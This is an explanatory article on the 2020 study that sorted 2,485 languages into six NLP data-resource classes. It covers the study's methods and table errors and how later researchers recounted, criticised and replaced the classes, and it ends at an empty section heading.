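# "The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World": the 2020 study, its reception and Sebastin Santy's later work

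## How the study sorted languages into six classes

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems for handling human language, such as translation programs and chatbots. Most of these systems learn from data, and some languages have far more data than others. To measure this inequality, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much data existed for each, from 0 (almost none) to 5 (the most). It also counted how often research papers mentioned the languages in each class. Other researchers have since used these classes as a shorthand for how well served a language is.

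The paper's five authors, Pratik Joshi, Sebastin Santy, Amar Budhiraja, Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury, all worked at Microsoft Research India. Joshi, Santy and Budhiraja contributed equally, according to a note on the first page. The five presented the work in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, in a special track for papers assessing where the field stood and where it was going.

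### Dutch and Somali

The paper opens with two national languages, X and Y, which the authors name only in the last line of the conclusion. X is Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Y is Somali, with about 18 million. At the time, the Dutch Wikipedia had about 2 million articles and the Somali one about 5,500. In the two dataset catalogues the authors searched, 69 items contained Dutch and 2 contained Somali. Dutch had 1.6 times as many native speakers, but about 35 times as many datasets and more than 360 times as many Wikipedia articles.

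The difference showed in the products people could use. In the slides for their talk, Joshi and colleagues translated the English sentence "The tiger moved across the grass" into each language and back. It came back unchanged from Dutch, but from Somali it came back as "Beans moved on grass".

Resources for Somali have grown since, though slowly. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) puts the number of speakers at 25 million and notes that several large multilingual web collections already include Somali text. It describes itself as the first public, curated dataset devoted to a single language of the Horn of Africa, where Amharic and Oromo have more speakers than Somali.

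The study used dataset catalogues to measure how much labelled data a language has, and Wikipedia to measure how much unlabelled data it has. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers that a system should learn, such as a sentence paired with its translation or a film review marked as favourable. Unlabelled data, such as a Wikipedia article, is plain text with no answers attached. Most older methods learned from labelled examples, so a language with two datasets gave developers very little to work with.

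Pretraining made unlabelled text more valuable. Developers first train a model on a large amount of such text, for instance by having the model predict missing words, and then train it further on a smaller labelled set for a particular task. Google pretrained mBERT, one of the best-known models of this kind in 2020, on Wikipedia text in many languages at once. This made zero-shot transfer possible, which means using a model for a task in one language when its labelled training data for that task was in other languages. For example, a multilingual model trained to recognise favourable reviews from English examples alone may also sort Somali reviews fairly well if its pretraining text included Somali.

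Joshi and colleagues thought the old complaint about unequal data needed another look in 2020 because they saw recent advances as both widening and narrowing the gap between languages. Neural networks need far more training data than earlier systems, which widens the gap between languages such as Dutch and Somali. Zero-shot transfer narrows it because it needs labelled data in only some languages. They asked what would happen to different languages if zero-shot transfer fulfilled its promise.

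Zero-shot transfer of this sort doesn't need labels in every language, but it still needs a large amount of unlabelled text in each, so it can do a lot for a language with plenty of text but few labels and almost nothing for one that lacks both. The usual term, "low-resource language", covers both cases. It means a language with little data for building language technology, though researchers disagree about how little. To help predict how languages would fare in the future, a classification had to count labelled and unlabelled data separately.

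### Two counts for each language

For labelled data, the researchers counted the datasets listed for each language by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). They knew of other collections, including PanLex, a large database of words in many languages, and OLAC, which gathers information about text collections, recordings and dictionaries. They used only LDC and ELRA because those catalogues hold standardised datasets of established quality that earlier research had used, and because they wanted to stay close to the data used in papers at ACL and its sister conferences.

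Counting datasets in LDC and ELRA is defensible, but a low count may mean that a language's researchers keep their data elsewhere. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) point out in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* that both charge for membership and for some of their data, which puts them out of reach of many researchers with little money. Somali, for example, moves from class 1 to class 2 once the count includes datasets on Hugging Face, a public website where researchers and companies share data and models.

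For unlabelled data, the authors counted Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is free and easy to obtain, it covers a broad range of facts, and developers were already pretraining models on it. It also covers more languages than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In late 2021, Ranathunga and de Silva found 318 languages with a Wikipedia, excluding constructed ones such as Esperanto, and 160 languages in Common Crawl. They objected to counting pages because discussion pages and users' personal pages inflate the total, so they counted articles when they rebuilt the classes.

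Each dataset counts as one, whatever its size. A few hours of recorded speech add as much to a language's score as several million translated sentences. Joshi and colleagues gave two reasons for not adding up individual examples instead. The first is that tasks differ in how many examples they need. A competitive translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, while a competent question-answering system needs around 100,000 questions. The second is that the units differ, since developers measure speech in hours and translations in sentences. They assumed instead that each new dataset represents a certain amount of effort spent on a language. That assumption is fairly rough, since some datasets take years and others a few weeks, but it gave them a number they could look up for every language on the list. They could not have looked up a more direct measure of effort, such as the hours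 needed to collect the data, because nobody publishes it.

The procedure from there is short:

1. Count the labelled datasets for each language in the LDC and ELRA catalogues.
2. Count the pages in that language's Wikipedia.
3. Plot every language as a point, with one count on each axis.
4. Divide the plot into six regions and number them from 0 to 5.

The last step is the least transparent because the authors give no numeric boundaries between the classes. They report finding "a set of distinct partitions" and drew a curve around each class in their chart, but they don't say how many datasets move a language from class 1 to class 2, or how many pages separate class 3 from class 1. They published the class of every language on a website, but anyone who wants to classify a language with newer data has to guess the boundaries.

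Joshi and colleagues give Bengali as an example of class 3 in the paper but of class 4 in the slides. Without stated thresholds, a reader can't tell which placement follows from the counts.

The boundary between class 0 and the other classes is easier to reconstruct. Classes 1 to 5 hold 294 languages in total, close to the 318 Wikipedias that Ranathunga and de Silva counted about a year later. The study also describes class 0 as having no representation in any of the resources examined. To be placed above class 0, a language therefore probably needed little more than its own Wikipedia, under the same name the study used for the language.

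### The six classes

Every class received a nickname as well as a number, and the authors describe the whole scheme as positions in a race.

| Class | Name | Example languages | Number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Popoloca, Wallisian, Bora | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Konkani, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 19 |
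| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Cebuano, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Hungarian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Korean | 18 |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French | 7 |

Joshi and colleagues give a forecast for each class. They write that bringing class 0 languages into the digital world would take an enormous and "probably impossible" effort. Pretraining puts these languages further behind other languages, because it relies on unlabeled text and they have virtually none.

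Class 1 languages have some unlabelled text and almost no labelled data. The authors thought these languages' position could improve within years, provided an organised movement drew attention to them and collected labelled datasets. Class 2 languages already have a small number of labelled datasets. The authors took this as a sign that researchers and language communities are active, and expected promising tools in a few years.

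Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web and had already benefited from pretraining, but too little effort on labelled data held them back. Class 4 languages have dedicated research communities and about as much unlabelled text as class 5 languages. They lack only some of the labelled data, and the authors believed they could catch up with class 5. The seven languages in class 5 have had massive investment from industry and governments and benefit from every new advance.

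Each class number reflects two measurements, labelled data and plain text, though people often treat the classes as a single scale. Going by the descriptions, a class 2 language differs from a class 1 language mainly in its labelled data, while a class 3 language differs from both mainly in how much plain text it has. A language can therefore move up by gaining either kind of data, and a developer can't tell from the number alone which kind is missing. Developers working on Zulu (class 2) and Cebuano (class 3), for example, probably need different things.

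Unlike the counts, the forecasts are judgements. The two counts don't measure how hard it would be to collect text for a class 0 language, and the study says that figures on collection time were unavailable. "Probably impossible" was a judgement about the methods of 2020, and it soon looked too pessimistic for many languages. According to Ranathunga and de Silva, Bapna and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could gather web text for about 1,500 languages, five times as many as the 294 that the 2020 study placed above class 0. The judgement holds up better for languages that people speak but seldom write, because little text exists to collect.

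### How many languages, and how many speakers

The study classified 2,485 languages, about a third of the 7,674 spoken first languages that Glottolog, a reference catalogue many linguists use, listed on its *About Languoids* page in March 2026. Joshi and colleagues mention more than 7,000 languages. If the remaining languages also lack datasets and a Wikipedia, which seems very likely for nearly all of them, class 0 contains about 96% of languages, compared with 88% in the paper.

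The list also has some duplicates. Ranathunga and de Silva noticed that it includes the main language of Sri Lanka twice, as Sinhala and as Sinhalese. This divided the language's resources between two entries, and Sinhala ended up in class 0 and Sinhalese in class 1.

The speaker figures have a larger problem, because the table that summarises the classes exists in two versions. One is in the July 2020 conference proceedings, and the other is in a revision that the authors posted online in January 2021. The number of languages in each class is the same in both, but nearly everything else in the table changed.

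| Class | Languages | Share of languages, 2020 | Share of languages, 2021 | Speakers, 2020 | Speakers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 88.38% | 88.17% | 1.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | 222 | 5.49% | 8.93% | 30 million | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | 19 | 0.36% | 0.76% | 5.7 million | 300 million |
| 3 | 28 | 4.42% | 1.13% | 1.8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 18 | 1.07% | 0.72% | 2.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
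| 5 | 7 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |

The 2020 figures cannot be right. The proceedings give class 2 a total of 5.7 million speakers, but another table in the same paper places Amharic, with 22 million, and Swahili, with 18 million, in that class. Adelani's more recent estimate for Amharic, in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), is higher still, at 32 million native speakers, or 57 million including second-language speakers. The class 1 total of 30 million is also too low, since Ranathunga and de Silva put the number of native speakers of one member, Gujarati, at 56 million. The percentages are wrong too, since 222 of 2,485 languages is 8.93%, not 5.49%.

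The errors may have come from an earlier sorting of the languages, though this is a guess. The wrong percentages add up to exactly 100, which would be odd if they were separate mistakes. They would fit a sorting in which class 3 held about 110 languages and class 1 about 136. If the authors later redrew the classes and updated only the number of languages, the other two columns would be left over from the earlier draft. That would also explain why the 2020 table has too many speakers in class 3 and too few in class 1.

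The revised table of Joshi and colleagues clears up these contradictions and is the one to cite. The paper's text still puts class 0 at 15% of all speakers, which matches the old table (1.2 billion out of 7.7 billion). The new figures, 1.0 billion out of 7.5 billion, come to about 13%. Both totals are close to the world's population at the time, so the authors appear to have counted each person once, by native language. The many people who use English or Swahili as a second language aren't counted under those languages.

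The correction changes the estimate of who stood to gain from multilingual models. On the 2020 figures, classes 1 and 2 had only about 36 million speakers between them, and nearly everyone outside the well-supported languages belonged to class 0, where the authors saw little hope. On the revised figures, classes 1 and 2 have 1.3 billion speakers, more than class 0. Zero-shot transfer was meant to help languages like theirs, which have at least some text for pretraining but very little labelled data.

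## What the study found about language structure and research papers

After sorting the languages by data, Joshi and colleagues looked for two other kinds of inequality. Languages with little data might have grammar that the well-supported languages lack, so systems built for English or Japanese never have to handle it. Researchers might also write about some classes of languages far more than others.

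### Grammar that the well-supported languages lack

Joshi and colleagues took their data on grammar from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database covering 2,679 languages. It has 192 typological features, which are structural properties linguists use to compare languages. Each feature has several possible values, called categories. For example, English and Japanese are in different categories for the order of verb and object, because English puts the verb first and Japanese puts the object first.

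The authors found that 549 of 1,139 categories (48%) occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of classes 3 to 5, and called these categories "ignored". The feature with the most ignored categories (23) describes multiple negative constructions in languages with subject-verb-object order. WALS records it for only 38 languages, including Wolof, Icelandic and Kilivila. The order of verb and object, which WALS records for 1,321 languages, had no ignored categories.

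The 48% figure is less striking given that classes 3 to 5 contain only 53 languages, compared with 2,432 in classes 0 to 2. Any group of 53 languages would lack many rare categories. A random sample of 53 of the study's languages would miss a category found in 30 languages about half the time, and one found in two languages 96% of the time. Many of the ignored categories are about that rare, since 23 categories among 38 languages leaves fewer than two languages for each. Joshi and colleagues didn't compare their 53 languages with random groups of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the 48% reflects anything special about well-supported languages.

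To show that the ignored categories matter in practice, the study used error rates from Artetxe and Schwenk's *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018). Artetxe and Schwenk had trained LASER, a system that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, on translated sentences in 93 languages. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar lists. In the test, LASER takes an English sentence and picks the most similar one from a set in another language. The error rate is the percentage of cases in which it picks the wrong sentence.

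| Language | Ignored categories | Error rate from English (%) | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0 | 8.30 | 8.2 million |
| Kabyle | 8 | 39.10 | 15,000 |
| Swahili | 8 | 45.64 | 173,000 |
| Amharic | 9 | 60.71 | 88,000 |
| Breton | 7 | 83.50 | 29,000 |

Joshi and colleagues compared Amharic's 60.71% with 7.8% for Arabic, another Semitic language. The Arabic figure is for the opposite direction, from Arabic to English, but the correct figure is only slightly higher.

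The larger problem is that LASER had about 93 times as many training sentences for Arabic as for Amharic. Either the unusual grammar or the scarce data could explain the errors, and it's impossible to tell which from a handful of languages that have both. Within the group, the error rate also doesn't follow the number of ignored categories, since Breton has the fewest of the four but the highest error rate.

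Kabyle doesn't fit the data explanation either, because it had the least training text of the four and the fewest errors. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, note that LASER's training data included sentences from Tatoeba, which also supplied the test, and that the two sets overlapped heavily. Kabyle's low error rate may therefore come partly from sentences the system had already seen.

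A newer model, LaBSE, allows a better comparison. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*. It supports 109 languages, including Amharic and Swahili but not Breton or Kabyle. Reimers and Gurevych ran LASER and LaBSE on the same test. LaBSE's accuracy was much higher than LASER's for Amharic (94.0% against 42.0%) and Swahili (88.6% against 57.6%), about the same for Breton (17.3% against 15.8%), and much lower for Kabyle (6.2% against 58.1%). Among Breton's close relatives, LaBSE scored 93.6% on Welsh, which it supports, and 12.8% on Cornish, which it doesn't. The two systems differ in design as well as data, but LaBSE made few errors on Amharic despite the language's unusual grammar. Missing training data was probably the main cause of the error rates that Joshi and colleagues reported.

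Structure might still have a smaller effect. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Even after they controlled for model size and the amount of text, a language's type of word structure helped predict how well a model did. The models did worse on agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many small parts. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant in a second set of models, whose training data was adjusted for the extra bytes that some languages need to express the same content.

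In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute both how languages are grouped and how scores are compared between them, and they regard the question as open. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) favours the amount and representativeness of training data as the main explanation, though its sample of languages is small.

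### Counting languages in papers

To measure researchers' attention, Joshi and colleagues collected papers from 11 venues and recorded which languages each paper mentioned. The venues were ACL, seven other conferences and competitions, two journals, and the field's workshops, which they counted as one venue. The conferences included LREC, which specialises in language resources such as datasets. The appendix gives paper counts for ten of the venues, totalling 44,246 papers, 40% of them from workshops.

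Counting mentions of a language is a poor way to measure how much researchers study it. A paper that tests a multilingual model on 100 languages adds as many mentions as 100 papers about one language each, and papers about English often don't name it. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the languages studied in 7,906 recent papers. They counted a paper as English if it named no language but used well-known English test sets. By that count, 78% of the papers studied only English and 4% studied a single language other than English, which was Chinese in half of those cases.

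Joshi and colleagues summarised the spread of mentions at each conference with entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. For one venue in one year, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each language, find the share of papers that mention it.
2. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares, so that the results, p₁, p₂ and so on, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where ln is the natural logarithm.

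Suppose a conference's papers mention only three languages. The entropy is 0.64 if their shares of the mentions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, compared with 1.10 if the shares are equal. A higher number means mentions are spread more evenly or over more languages.

Entropy rose markedly in the 2010s at four large conferences, ACL, LREC, EMNLP and NAACL. The study suggests that growing interest in cross-lingual methods might explain the rise. That seems plausible, but then part of the rise could come from papers that list dozens of languages without examining any of them closely. Its introduction describes something similar for Somali, which researchers had mostly overlooked until papers on zero-shot learning began to mention it.

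Entropy doesn't show which languages gain, so the authors also scored each class separately. They ranked all languages at a venue by how many papers mentioned them, took 1 divided by each language's rank, and averaged the results over the class to get its mean reciprocal rank. They reported the inverse, so a low score means that papers mention the class often. A class whose languages ranked 1st, 2nd and 4th would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 and a score of 1.7.

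The number of languages in a class strongly affects this score, because only one language can rank first. The third column below gives the score each class would get if its languages held all the top ranks.

| Class | Languages | Best possible score | ACL | LREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 265 | 725 | 811 |
| 1 | 222 | 37 | 372 | 261 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.4 | 157 | 104 |
| 3 | 28 | 7.1 | 63 | 45 |
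| 4 | 18 | 5.2 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.7 | 3 | 2 |

Class 0 could not score below about 265 even if its languages took the top 2,191 places, so comparing its 725 with class 5's 3 greatly exaggerates the difference. (LREC's score of 2 for class 5 is below the possible minimum, perhaps because the authors dropped the decimals.) Classes 2 and 4 are almost the same size, so their scores can be compared fairly. At ACL, class 2 scored 157 and class 4 scored 20, which means class 2 languages did receive much less attention.

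Joshi and colleagues concluded that LREC and the workshops were the most inclusive venues for every class. The scores mostly support this for classes 1 to 5, but for class 0 LREC scored 811, which is worse than ACL's 725 and ranks eighth among the 11 venues. The researchers also wrote that newer conferences had been more inclusive than older ones, but for class 2 the competition SemEval (296) and the journal TACL (180), both much younger than ACL, scored worse than ACL (157).

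The scores for class 0 deserve particular caution. One language ranked 10th adds as much to the average as 100 languages ranked 1,000th, so a few frequently mentioned languages can improve the whole class's score. The authors also don't explain how they ranked languages with equal counts, and many class 0 languages must have tied at zero in a journal such as TACL, which had only 280 papers.

Recent surveys of NLP research on African languages found the same concentration on a few languages. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), about 20% of the languages covered appear in at least 10 papers and over 70% in fewer than five. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how many people speak a language and how many papers study it, and points to institutional support, available data and language policy as stronger influences.

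### Looking for research communities

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether a language has a few dedicated researchers or many occasional ones, which counts of mentions don't show. They adapted word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, by training a small network to predict the words around it. They gave a vector to every author, language and venue, and trained the network to predict words in the titles and abstracts of the associated papers. An author who writes mostly about Turkish should have a vector close to the one for Turkish.

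For each language, they then found the closest authors, and for each of those authors, the 20 closest languages. An author contributed 1 if the original language came first in their list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, or 0 if it was missing. They averaged these values over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest authors, and then over all languages in a class. They interpreted a high score as a sign of a focused community.

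| Class | 5 closest authors | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Class 0 always scores highest and class 2 always lowest, but the order of the other classes changes with the number of authors included. With 15 authors, class 5 comes second. The scores therefore don't follow the pattern Joshi and colleagues described, a decline from class 0 to class 5 with class 2 as the exception. They saw hope in that pattern for languages with small but committed groups of researchers.

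Even the high score of class 0 may be weak evidence of dedicated communities, because a single paper can produce a high score. If only one paper mentions a language, the language's vector depends entirely on that paper's title and abstract. Its authors' vectors depend on the same words, so they will probably lie close to the language's vector, especially if the authors have published little else. The study's map of the vectors leaves out class 0 because its languages appeared too rarely to give stable positions.

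Low scores are also hard to interpret. With the 10 closest authors, Burmese scored 0.02, Igbo 0.13 and Javanese 0.23, which the authors saw as a possible sign that researchers were neglecting languages with millions of speakers. But they also attributed the lower scores of popular languages to the many people working on them. A low score could therefore mean too few researchers or a great many, and a count of papers and authors for each language would have shown which.

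### What the authors proposed to ACL

Joshi and colleagues considered special conference tracks for low-resource languages but feared that these would marginalise the languages further. They preferred to add questions about language to the forms that all authors and reviewers fill in. They suggested asking "Do your methods and experiments apply (or scale) to a range of languages?" and whether the findings contribute to the inclusion of various languages.

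ACL now asks authors about languages, though in different terms. Since December 2021, ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for ACL and its sister conferences, has required authors to complete a responsible research checklist. The service asks them to describe the limits of their claims, for instance if they tested only a few languages, and to consider whether their work gives some languages too much or too little exposure. They should also report the language of their data, even for common test sets. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and reviewers take the answers into account. The completed checklists have appeared alongside accepted papers since EMNLP 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced that June.

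None of this shows that the 2020 study changed the forms. The main sources named in the checklist are a checklist from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and two papers on data use and reproducibility. The checklist refers to a 2016 paper by Hovy and Spruit for the question about exposure, but it doesn't mention Joshi and colleagues.

Asking whether a method works for many languages can also harm the languages the authors wanted to help. Barkhordar and colleagues used a language model to search 15,645 peer reviews for comments in which reviewers judged a paper by the language it studied rather than its merit. The model flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, but only 0.4% of reviews of English papers. Among the comments checked by hand, the most common complaint, at 62% of the negative cases, was that a paper hadn't shown its results would hold for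 other languages, even though it had never claimed they would.

Part of the gap may reflect the kind of paper, since dataset papers attract more such comments and often concern a single language. But most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so the true rate could be higher if biased reviews lead to rejections. Barkhordar and colleagues recommend guidelines under which reviewers judge each paper against its stated scope. Reviewers would then expect good evidence about Korean from a paper on Korean grammar, and evidence from many languages when a paper's claims cover all languages.

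## How later researchers recounted, criticised and replaced the classes

Researchers still use the 2020 classes to compare how well models work in different languages. They often merge the six classes into low-resource (0 to 2), middle (3) and high-resource (4 and 5) groups. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) call the classification a "foundational reference" before replacing it. These comparisons assume that the classes are roughly right and that languages should be sorted by the data available for them, but later work questions both assumptions.

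### Counting again with Hugging Face

Ranathunga and de Silva tested how much a language's class depends on which data catalogues researchers search. They took 6,420 languages from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, after merging dialects and alternative names. Using data from late 2021, they sorted the languages into classes twice, first with LDC and ELRA, as in the 2020 study, and then with the datasets on Hugging Face added. Hugging Face had datasets for 189 of the languages, compared with 90 for LDC and 82 for ELRA.

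| Class | 2020 study | Recount with LDC and ELRA | Recount with Hugging Face added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 6,134 | 6,134 |
| 1 | 222 | 210 | 130 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 | 97 |
| 3 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Adding Hugging Face as a source changed the class of 87 languages, and 84 of them moved up. Welsh rose from class 1 to 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. These changes are between the two recounts, so they don't measure how many of the labels published in 2020 were wrong.

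Ranathunga and de Silva warn against relying on a hard classification built from only some of the available repositories. The warning matters less for studies that merge the classes into three groups. Of the 87 languages that changed class, 73 moved from class 1 to class 2, which both count as low-resource. Only the other 14, including Welsh, Azerbaijani and Ukrainian, moved to a different merged group.

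Afrikaans, Bosnian and Croatian moved to lower classes. Extra datasets can't lower a language's count, so the boundaries between the classes must have shifted from one recount to the next. Ranathunga and de Silva had to choose those boundaries themselves, so some of the upward moves may also depend on their choices.

Their main example of a misleading class is the pair Gujarati and Gorontalo, both in class 1 in 2020. Gorontalo, an endangered language of Indonesia, has about 1 million native speakers. Neither Google Translate nor Facebook supported it, and no paper in the ACL Anthology, the field's paper archive, mentioned it. Gujarati has 56 million native speakers, support from both companies and 189 papers. But adding Hugging Face to the count moved Gujarati to class 2 and left Gorontalo in class 1, so the example is stronger evidence against an incomplete count of resources than against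 counting them at all.

Even the larger count missed a lot of data. Ranathunga and de Silva checked the first 100 papers from LREC 2022 and found that 56 presented new datasets. Only 5 of the 56 had data in a public repository, though most reported releasing it somewhere, often on a personal page. In a survey of 81 researchers, 13 said they hadn't known that free public repositories existed. LDC and ELRA were less popular than several other repositories, including Hugging Face.

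The overall pattern of inequality was the same in the recount. No language left class 0, and the same seven languages remained in class 5. Nearly all endangered languages were in class 0, and every class 5 language had many speakers and official or institutional support.

### What a single scale leaves out

Even a complete count of datasets would miss much of what people mean by "low-resource". In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on such languages to see how each used the term. Monojit Choudhury co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 study. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at about 40%. Others included a shortage of speakers, linguists or computing power, a lack of use by governments and schools, and communities having little say over what developers build.

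Languages in the same class can differ greatly in these respects. Nigatu and colleagues compared two from each of the three lowest classes:

- In class 0, Warlpiri in Australia has four times as many speakers as Numma-guhooni in Kenya, and Ethnologue rates Warlpiri as stable and Numma-guhooni as endangered. (The 2020 study lists Numma-guhooni as Dahalo, a name that Nigatu and colleagues avoid as derogatory.)
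- In class 1, about 2,000 people speak Cherokee, which is endangered. Greenlandic has about 50,000 speakers, and schools in Greenland teach in it.
- In class 2, Zulu has about six times as many speakers as Konkani, and many Konkani speakers outside its home region now give another language as their native one.

These differences affect what would help each language. Greenlandic might benefit from more digital text, since the state and the schools already keep the language in use. Cherokee already has more digital support than Greenlandic, by Ethnologue's rating. Collecting more data from its 2,000 speakers would do little to create new speakers, so Nigatu and colleagues would focus on reviving the language instead.

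In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) rejects placing all languages on one scale from poor to rich. On such a scale, every language short of data looks like a defective version of English. Bird instead distinguishes standardised languages, which have a settled written form, from local languages, which are small and mainly spoken. Between them are contact languages, such as Aboriginal English, which people use to talk to outsiders and neighbouring communities.

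Bird lives and works with speakers of Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, and found little local interest in transcribing recordings word for word. People were keener to discuss the important words in a recording and pass on the knowledge in it. Technology could help by finding those words in old recordings or by supporting language learners. Bird also quotes Kuhn, who writes about Indigenous languages in Canada. Of the Indigenous communities Kuhn's team spoke with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation between their language and English or French.

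During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the government's advice came across in Yolŋu communities, also in northern Australia, as an instruction to stand apart from each other. Many families lived in overcrowded houses and couldn't follow it, and officials had bypassed the elders responsible for deciding how to share such news. A better translation system would have made the wording more fluent, but the advice would still have been unsuitable. The elders asked to work through the information together with the authorities.

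Much of Bird's evidence comes from one region, and Bird accepts the usual aim of more data and better tools for languages with a standard written form, such as Zulu and Irish. The objection therefore applies mainly to class 0, which contains most of the small, spoken languages. A lack of data for these languages doesn't show that their communities want more data or the tools it would make possible.

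A simple count is still useful to developers, who need to know how much data exists before choosing a method. Researchers can also repeat it for thousands of languages, which they could hardly do with a judgement about what each community wants. The count also predicts which languages companies support. In the recount with Hugging Face, Google Translate covered no class 0 languages, 3% of class 1, 45% of class 2 and at least 95% of each higher class. The classes cause problems when researchers also use them to stand for speakers, documentation and technology. Nigatu and colleagues recommend keeping the 2020 classes as the term for how much data a language has, and using separate scales for the other three.

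### Sorting languages by the amount of web text

Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good lab also use a count to sort languages, but their tiers are based on the number of words each language has in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They argue that the 2020 classes predate modern large language models and that the amount of web text in many languages has changed a great deal since. For each tier, they suggest a way to make language models usable in those languages.

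| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate questions into English and answers back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Pretrain an existing model further on the language |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Light extra training for particular tasks |
| High | Over 100 billion | Existing models already work well |

The stated boundaries are a clear improvement, since anyone can reclassify a language when more text appears. Zamir and colleagues describe the boundaries as indicative, and a million words can hold more content in one language than in another. In Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, one long word often expresses what takes several in English. The tiers also drop labelled data, which was half of the original classification.

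The researchers tried the method for low-tier languages on Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi, and Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. They started from Gemma 3, a multilingual model that Google had released publicly, and adapted it in three steps:

1. Continue the pretraining on equal parts of real text in the language, English text machine-translated into it, and ordinary English text.
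2. Train the model on questions and answers, many of them also machine-translated.
3. Combine the new model's internal values with those of the original, so that it keeps its other languages and most of its safety training.

The table gives average scores over 12 sets of test questions and translation tasks. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Chichewa | Māori |
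|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Adapted, 4 billion | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| Adapted, 12 billion | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.9 | 45.5 |

In both languages, the smaller adapted model did better than an original model nearly seven times its size. These averages may overstate the improvement, because most of the tests and much of the training data were machine-translated. But on one test, a set of general-knowledge questions translated by professional human translators, the adapted models scored 8 to 13 points higher than the originals of the same size, so most of the improvement is probably real. The largest original model still beat the adapted 12-billion-parameter model on the Māori version of that test.

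In the recount with LDC and ELRA, Chichewa and Māori were both in class 1, the class that the 2020 study hoped new labelled datasets would help. Results for both languages did improve, but mostly by other means. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model before its question-and-answer training, raw Chichewa web text alone raised the average score from 40.0 to 48.8. Cleaning that text and adding English and translated text raised it to 51.8, so about three quarters of the gain came from plain text already on the web.

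Inuktitut was in class 1 too, and Hugging Face moved all three languages to class 2. The new tiers separate them, because Inuktitut has too little web text for further pretraining. Zamir and colleagues instead built a translation system for it, which scored about 4 points higher than Microsoft's commercial translator on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. They then tested three OpenAI models on general-knowledge questions in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English beforehand raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for GPT-5, the newest model they tested, though no longer current.

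Developers could repeat this for few other languages with so little web text, because the translation system learned partly from the Nunavut Hansard, the published debates of a Canadian legislature that works in both Inuktitut and English. The new tiers don't count labelled data such as translated sentence pairs, so a developer who looked only at the word count would not know that Inuktitut had them.

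### Whether the gap has narrowed

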